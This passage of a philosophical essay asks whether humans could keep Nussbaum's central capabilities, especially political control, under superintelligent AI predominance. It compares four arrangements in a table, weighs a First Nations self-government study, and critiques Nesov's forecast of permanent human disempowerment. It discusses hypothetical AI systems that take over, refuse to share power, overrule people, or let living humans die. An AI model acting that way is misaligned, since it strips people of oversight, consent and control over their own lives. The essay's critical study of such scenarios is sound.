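One could object that a framework drawn from democratic theory was bound to reject an AI ruler. Rost answers that if he had rigged the framework, it would not give mixed results for existing institutions such as central banks and the European Commission. That is a fair reply, though his conditions do assume that people must be able to understand and check whoever governs them, as he acknowledges. He may overstate how much people need to understand. A farmer can't follow the calculations behind a dam, but she can see that her field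 is under water, and a court could order compensation without following the calculations. People could contest many decisions by their results. This would be harder where the harm was slow or hidden, or where only the AI could say what would have happened otherwise.

Limits answer Sparrow if humans can enforce them, but if an AI system keeps to them only because it wants to, he will say that humans are still at its mercy. Suppose human crews ran the only power stations that supplied the data centres and could shut them down. AI systems would then need something from people again, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this kind of need made governments answer to citizens. But the AI systems would no longer predominate, at least over electricity, and they would have a strong reason to build their own power stations.

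A limit could also hold because AI systems enforced it on one another. Rost considers only a single AI and says that several systems with different goals might do better on non-domination. If five equally strong systems had each promised to defend the rulings of a human court, none of them could safely defy it alone. Humans would be in a position like the woman with ten neighbours. All five systems could still turn on humans together. They might reach an agreement in seconds, or hardly need one if they were copies of the same model. Pettit holds that domination comes in degrees, so this arrangement could make people considerably freer without making them safe from domination.

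## Four arrangements compared across the whole list

The table rates each item under the four arrangements as secured, partly secured or not secured, because people can be more or less exposed to a stronger party's power. "Secured" means people reach Nussbaum's threshold and nobody may push them below it at will. "Partly secured" means they have only some of what the item includes, or have it only by favour. "Not secured" means they lack the main capability in the item.

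The marks assume that AI systems keep the rules of each arrangement, leave the Earth habitable, and let humans have plenty of land, energy and medicine. The last column also assumes that humans can veto changes to their food supply, courts and basic rights.

| Item | Discretionary care | Guaranteed endowment | Separate self-government | Shared government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Life | Partly secured: long lives, by favour | Secured: protected income pays for care | Secured: people run their own hospitals | Secured: veto protects supplies |
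| 2. Bodily health | Partly secured: ample but revocable | Secured: protected food and housing | Secured: own farms, homes and clinics | Secured: veto protects supplies |
| 3. Bodily integrity | Not secured: travel and births need permission | Partly secured: safe home, no say over limits | Partly secured: own laws, no right to leave | Secured: veto covers new limits |
| 4. Senses, imagination and thought | Partly secured: good teaching, speech by permission | Partly secured: means to create, speech unprotected | Secured: own schools, press and churches | Secured: protected speech and schooling |
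| 5. Emotions | Partly secured: anger at the provider is risky | Secured: income doesn't depend on gratitude | Secured: people rely mainly on one another | Secured: complaints get an answer |
| 6. Practical reason | Partly secured: others can cancel any plan | Partly secured: long plans, conscience unprotected | Secured: own laws protect conscience | Secured: veto protects conscience |
| 7A. Affiliation: company | Partly secured: time together, meetings by permission | Partly secured: own halls, assembly unprotected | Secured: people need one another and may meet | Secured: protected assembly |
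| 7B. Affiliation: equal worth | Not secured: AI systems owe no answers | Not secured: owners, but still subjects | Partly secured: equals only at home | Secured: each side must answer the other |
| 8. Other species | Partly secured: pets and reserves, by favour | Partly secured: own land, exposed surroundings | Partly secured: own reserves, exposed rivers and birds | Secured: a say over the whole planet |
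| 9. Play | Secured: needs very little | Secured | Secured | Secured |
| 10A. Control: political | Not secured: no vote or appeal | Not secured: no share in government | Partly secured: home affairs only | Partly secured: humans can block more than they can start |
| 10B. Control: material | Not secured: everything is on loan | Partly secured: property, but no protection from searches | Partly secured: equal rights at home, none outside | Secured: one law for both sides |

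Adding up a column would be a mistake, because plenty of one capability doesn't make up for the lack of another. According to *Interview with Jonathan Wolff* (Berges, 2006), Wolff and de-Shalit take a similar view of disadvantage, which they call "plural".

### Marks that people might dispute

Nussbaum reports a finding that counts against the claim that discretionary care secures life and health if the provider has a perfect record. Wolff and de-Shalit found, in their work with recent immigrants in Britain and Israel, that security about the future mattered enormously to whether people could use and enjoy their other capabilities. Nussbaum concludes that we should ask how far each capability is protected from "the whims of the market or from power politics." A reliable AI provider might protect people's food from the market completely, but if a newer AI system displaced it, the old provider's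 record would not show how the new one would behave.

A strict judge might also mark practical reason "not secured" under discretionary care, because people whose homes can be taken back can plan very little. The table gives it a higher rating because they could still decide what makes a good life and live much of it from day to day, for example by praying, studying or caring for a parent.

Play is the only item the table marks as secured under discretionary care. AI systems could take back the stadiums, but people need almost nothing to tell jokes or kick a ball about. To stop people playing, the systems would have to starve them or keep them apart, and those failures are counted under other items.

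Equal worth seems "not secured" under a guaranteed endowment if people own things but may never help to make the law. Some people would say it is partly secured, since owners can make claims that AI systems have to answer. But an unmarried woman in Victorian Britain could own a factory and sue her suppliers, and the law still ranked her below the men who worked for her and had the vote, because she couldn't vote for Parliament.

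The endowment's weak marks for thought, practical reason and company are easier to improve. An arrangement that guarantees income could also guarantee freedom of speech, conscience and assembly. This would require almost no resources from AI systems, though they would still make the laws alone.

The marks for shared government depend heavily on the veto. Without it, humans would have only their 0.8 percent of the votes against a trillion AI voters. A hostile majority could then limit births or seize land, and most of the marks in the column would fall to "partly secured" or lower.

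### How one capability affects another

Nussbaum takes two further ideas from Wolff and de-Shalit. A fertile functioning is one that tends to promote other capabilities. A corrosive disadvantage is a lack that does especially large damage in other parts of life. Owning land can be fertile for a woman, because it raises her status and gives her somewhere to go if her husband is violent. Domestic violence was corrosive for Vasanti, since it harmed her health, her friendships and her ability to plan. Governments with limited money can use these ideas to decide where to start.

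Property may support more of the capabilities on the list than anything else AI systems could hand over. The owner of a vineyard can plan twenty years ahead, criticise AI systems without fear of going hungry, hire her nephew, and leave a hedge for the birds. Property therefore helps with at least four items, though it doesn't help secure her right to vote.

Dependence on favour is probably the most damaging disadvantage, because it discourages people from speaking freely, showing anger and starting long projects. Poor education does its damage more slowly. If people could no longer understand a budget or a bill, both the endowment and shared government could get worse over a few generations without anyone changing the rules.

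Nussbaum objects that Wolff and de-Shalit's account of "fertile functioning" leaves unclear whether friendships themselves have the good effects or whether being able to form them is enough. The same question arises if AI systems run a town's schools while the residents keep an unused right to take over. The residents already have the benefit if the opportunity is enough, but if the benefit comes from the activity, some of them have to run the schools.

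### Self-government and youth suicide in British Columbia

The best-known evidence that self-government might be fertile concerns suicide among young people in Canada's First Nations, as most of the country's indigenous peoples are called. *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada’s First Nations*, by Chandler and Lalonde, compared 196 bands (officially recognised communities) in British Columbia over five years in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In that time, 97 First Nations people aged 15 to 24 killed themselves, or about 108 per 100,000 a year, compared with 24 per 100,000 for all young people in the province.

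Chandler and Lalonde used mainly government records to check each band for six markers of what they call cultural continuity. The rates below are suicides per 100,000 young people a year.

| Marker | Bands with it | Bands without it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-government | 18.2 | 121.0 |
| Most pupils in band-run schools | 71.1 | 116.2 |
| Early action to claim traditional land | 86.8 | 147.3 |
| Some control of health services | 89.0 | 125.1 |
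| Control of police and fire services | 99.0 | 123.7 |
| A building for cultural use | 99.4 | 128.7 |

The study's rates for schools don't match the shares of young people and deaths it reports, which imply rates of about 56 and 123. Bands with none of the six markers had a youth suicide rate of 137.5, and bands with all six had no youth suicides.

Chandler and Lalonde had earlier asked teenagers to explain how they could still be the same person after changing so much. More than four in five of those who were actively suicidal could not, while the others always found some answer. Chandler and Lalonde think that people who can't connect themselves to a future have less reason to protect it, and that a community that looks after its past and controls its own affairs helps them make that connection.

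The numbers behind these rates are very small. An average band had about 91 young people, so a single death in five years would give it a rate of about 220. Chandler and Lalonde emphasize that 111 of the 196 bands had no youth suicides, but about 119 would have had none if 97 deaths had fallen at random among 196 bands of equal size. They later wrote that more than 90 percent of these suicides occurred in less than 10 percent of the bands, which can't be right if 85 bands had at least one.

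The gap for self-government is harder to explain by chance. The self-governing bands' rate of 18.2 comes from only two deaths among 2,201 young people, but at the other bands' rate there would have been about 13. Even so, one suicide sometimes leads to others nearby, and three more deaths in one of these bands would have raised the rate to 45.

Chandler and Lalonde, in *Cultural Continuity as a Moderator of Suicide Risk among Canada’s First Nations*, also covered 1993 to 2000 and included adults. They added two markers: women holding most seats on the band council, and band control of child and family services. Suicide rates were again lower where each marker was present, and the bands with high or low rates were mostly the same as before. That makes luck a less likely explanation, though they admit that some bands without suicides may be those "whose luck has not yet run out."

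The cause of the difference is much harder to establish. No band had self-government without other markers, and most self-governing bands had nearly all of them, so the studies can't isolate its effect. A community with fewer troubles may also find it easier to win control of its affairs. Chandler and Lalonde considered a similar possibility, that officials might hand over child services according to how serious they thought a community's problems were. Poverty doesn't seem to explain the pattern, since six rough measures of it, such as crowding and unemployment, were only weakly related to suicide. But *Is Suicide a Water Justice Issue?* lists many other risks, including racial discrimination and child-welfare policies that disrupt families. *The RISC research project*, which is about injuries in First Nations, describes the link as not causal.

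Researchers also disagree about what the markers measure. *Cultural continuity, traditional Indigenous language, and diabetes in Alberta First Nations* suggests that they may partly reflect local autonomy. *Trends in Adolescent Suicide by Method in the US, 1999-2020* counts five of the original six as signs of advocacy, protest and empowerment, and only the cultural building as a sign of culture. The difference would matter to a preserved humanity. If people benefit from controlling local services, AI systems could hand over that control. If they benefit from winning it from a stronger government, being given self-government might help much less. And if culture protects people, they could keep up their languages and ceremonies under a guaranteed endowment too.

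The evidence makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that self-government is fertile. First Nations had also lost land and children to the Canadian state, so young people in a comfortable human population might respond quite differently.

### Levine on who creates capabilities

Many of the markers were things people did together. The one for fire services, for example, depended largely on whether a band owned its firefighting equipment. The civic scholar Peter Levine, in *introducing the Capabilities Approach*, complains that Nussbaum leaves too little room for this kind of work. He points out that she often writes as if people were recipients of government action, as when she says government has the job of making people able to live with dignity.

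Levine thinks people owe capabilities to one another. They may use a government to provide them, but they make that government every day by voting, paying taxes and teaching the next generation of leaders. They also make families, churches and neighbourhoods. He thinks Nussbaum's theory doesn't address how people are supposed to get a good government.

If Nussbaum's government were only a provider, a kind and efficient AI system could replace it, and discretionary care would come close to her ideal. She would reject that conclusion because she thinks democracy has an irreplaceable part in setting the threshold and wants every policy to respect people's practical reason. Levine's criticism shows how much her rejection depends on those parts of her theory. It also counts against a guaranteed endowment that pays for everything and requires nothing from anyone, because people would have less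 reason to do things together.

His view works less well for what people need from AI systems. Neighbours can start a school just by cooperating, but to make a stronger party answer their claims, they would also need some way to put pressure on it. Levine's "we the people" can make a government because nobody outside the people holds more power than they do, which would no longer be true under AI predominance.

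### Whether a human territory would really govern itself

First Nations bands also show that a community can run many of its own affairs beside a much stronger government. But Chandler and Lalonde recount that in the 1960s, government authorities took large numbers of indigenous children from their parents and placed them with non-indigenous families or in institutions. Many bands have since worked to win control of child protection.

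Canada could still send police onto any band's reserve, but First Nations people can sue the government, vote in Canadian elections and appeal to other Canadians. People in a separate human territory would have less recourse, with no vote on what AI systems did beyond the border and probably no court there to hear their case.

A society can govern itself without an army, as Costa Rica has done since 1948. But other countries would object if someone invaded Costa Rica, while a human territory might have nobody outside to object on its behalf unless some AI systems were willing to restrain others.

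Control of resources is a separate problem. Egypt gets nearly all its fresh water from the Nile, and Ethiopia has built a huge dam upstream. Egypt can still write its own laws, but Egyptians have reason to care about decisions made in a country where they can't vote. A human territory would depend in the same way on AI systems for its rivers, climate and even sunlight. Having its own power stations and several years' supply of grain would give it time to negotiate after a cutoff, but wouldn't help much if AI systems blocked the Sun.

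The best test of the territory's self-government is what happens when it decides something that AI systems oppose. They might not care if its parliament banned AI tutors or added a public holiday. If it voted to build a rival AI system, they would probably stop it, and might have a good reason. The harder cases lie between these, such as refusing medical monitoring or sheltering someone whom AI systems want to arrest. The territory has some real self-government if it sometimes gets its way in such cases, but if it gets its way only when AI systems are indifferent, they still make the important decisions.

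The table marks political control as "partly secured" because the territory's people would at least decide a great deal about how they live together. Anyone who thinks decisions count only if nobody could overrule them would mark it "not secured".

### Permanent disempowerment and the case for a small domain

Vladimir Nesov argues in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that humanity will probably survive but without power if AI companies carry on as they are. In a comment on the essay, he guesses a 20 percent chance of extinction, 2 percent that humanity gets a significant share of the universe, and perhaps 1 percent for a future that people would strongly reject. That leaves roughly 77 percent for permanent disempowerment.

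He expects people's lives in that future to be good. Humans treat farm animals badly because they want something from them, and endangered species usually suffer because saving them takes a lot of resources. Superintelligent AI systems would need nothing from humans and could preserve them with very few resources. The systems would only have to care about humans as much as people would care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses that people could leave alone while giving up almost nothing. Training on human writing might give them that much concern. They could then make human life as good as humanity's share of resources allowed, even leaving people some problems to solve for themselves.

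Nesov regrets that humanity would get only a tiny share of the roughly 4 billion galaxies within reach. No human could ever grow as capable as the AI systems in charge, and in the very distant future humanity's resources would run out sooner.

One commenter objects that this outcome rests on a fragile balance. If AI systems valued humans slightly less, they would let humans die out, and if they valued humans slightly more, they would give human opinions some weight. The balance may be less fragile than that, because humans could survive without power on very different shares of resources. Greenblatt thinks a trillionth of all resources might be enough to run people as computer programs, while AI systems that gave humanity a billion times more, or a thousandth of the total, would still keep almost everything.

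A more hopeful reader can accept Nesov's forecast and still think a small protected domain is enough for a full human life. Iceland has about 400,000 people on a small part of one planet, and they have a parliament, a literature and ordinary social lives. Nussbaum asks for a human life of normal length, which people can have without access to other stars. On this view, losing the stars would greatly limit what humanity could become, but it need not push any individual below the threshold.

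That reply is right about resources. But Icelanders can also leave, trade and make treaties, and their protection doesn't depend on one party's goodwill. Nesov's version of a protected domain might have none of this. He suggests that AI systems would make humanity harmless, perhaps by giving it no direct access to the physical world. People in such a domain could have an active parliament but no way to check what they had been told about the world outside.

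Nesov answers part of this worry by comparing superintelligent rule to physics. People obey the laws of physics in every detail, yet physics doesn't coerce them, so their decisions could still be their own in a world a superintelligence had arranged. The comparison works for rules that can never change, but an AI system could tighten its rules because of something people said about them.

His idea of preserving humanity also differs from Nussbaum's in whom it protects. In another comment, he says a very stingy superintelligence could let everyone now alive die and later restart humanity from genetic data and internet archives. He calls this preserving "the future of humanity", though he acknowledges that it kills the people now living. Nussbaum's capabilities belong to individuals, so this outcome would completely fail each of those people on the first item, life.

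### If no feasible arrangement meets the threshold

Shared government does best in the table, but it relies on a working human veto, which is incompatible with complete AI predominance. Every arrangement compatible with that predominance leaves political control below Nussbaum's threshold. One could conclude that all humans would be wronged in such a world, or that the threshold is utopian there and should be lowered.

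Nussbaum takes the second possibility seriously in general. If a country sets the threshold so high that nobody could meet it under present conditions, it will face tragic choices everywhere, and no ingenuity will remove them. If it sets the threshold too low, it can meet it easily but won't give people what dignity requires. A critic could say that asking for political control under AI predominance sets the threshold too high.

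But it matters why people can't have something. Nobody wronged a medieval peasant by failing to give him antibiotics, because nobody had any, but his lord could have given him a say in how the village was run and chose not to. Political control under AI predominance is usually more like the second case, because AI systems could share power if they were willing to. Their refusal doesn't make the demand utopian, since otherwise any ruler could lower the threshold by refusing to meet it.

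Nussbaum discusses a similar question, whether the threshold should be lower for poor countries. A lower one would seem disrespectful to people who were born there by chance, but a single threshold for everyone would require richer countries to share some of what they have. She also worries that a single threshold might be too dictatorial towards nations with different histories. People born under AI predominance have no more choice about it than people born in a poor country, and applying the same threshold to them would require AI to share power.

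The threshold could still be less demanding than it sounds. Nussbaum asks that people be able to participate effectively in the political choices that govern their lives, and this needn't include a vote on what happens in another galaxy. A human territory that ran its own affairs and could force AI systems to reconsider a dam upstream might come close enough to meeting it. That seems aspirational but not utopian, though it requires AI systems to give up some control.

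Sharing power could also do terrible harm in some cases, for instance if human voters would probably block the only defence against an engineered plague. Nussbaum would call that a tragic choice. Her example is Eteocles, in Aeschylus' *Seven against Thebes*, who must either kill his brother or let his city be destroyed. The city's destruction would clearly be worse, but killing his brother is still a horrible wrong. Similarly, AI systems might be right to overrule people in an emergency and still owe them something for it, such as an explanation and an early end to emergency rule.

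If the AI systems were only equipment, they couldn't wrong anyone, but the people who built them could. A poor single mother in the United States may have to choose between good care for her child and a decent income because some welfare rules make her take full-time work. Her choice is tragic, but other people wrote the rules and can change them. People still deciding how to build AI systems are in the same position as those rule-makers. Nesov argues that they could wait, even for a thousand years, and leave humanity far more than a sliver.

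Nussbaum also wants governments that can't yet get people over the threshold to move them closer to it. A country that can't afford secondary schools for everyone can still give every child a primary education. AI systems that refused to share government could likewise give people free speech and a right of appeal on top of their guaranteed income, and let them keep arguing for the vote.
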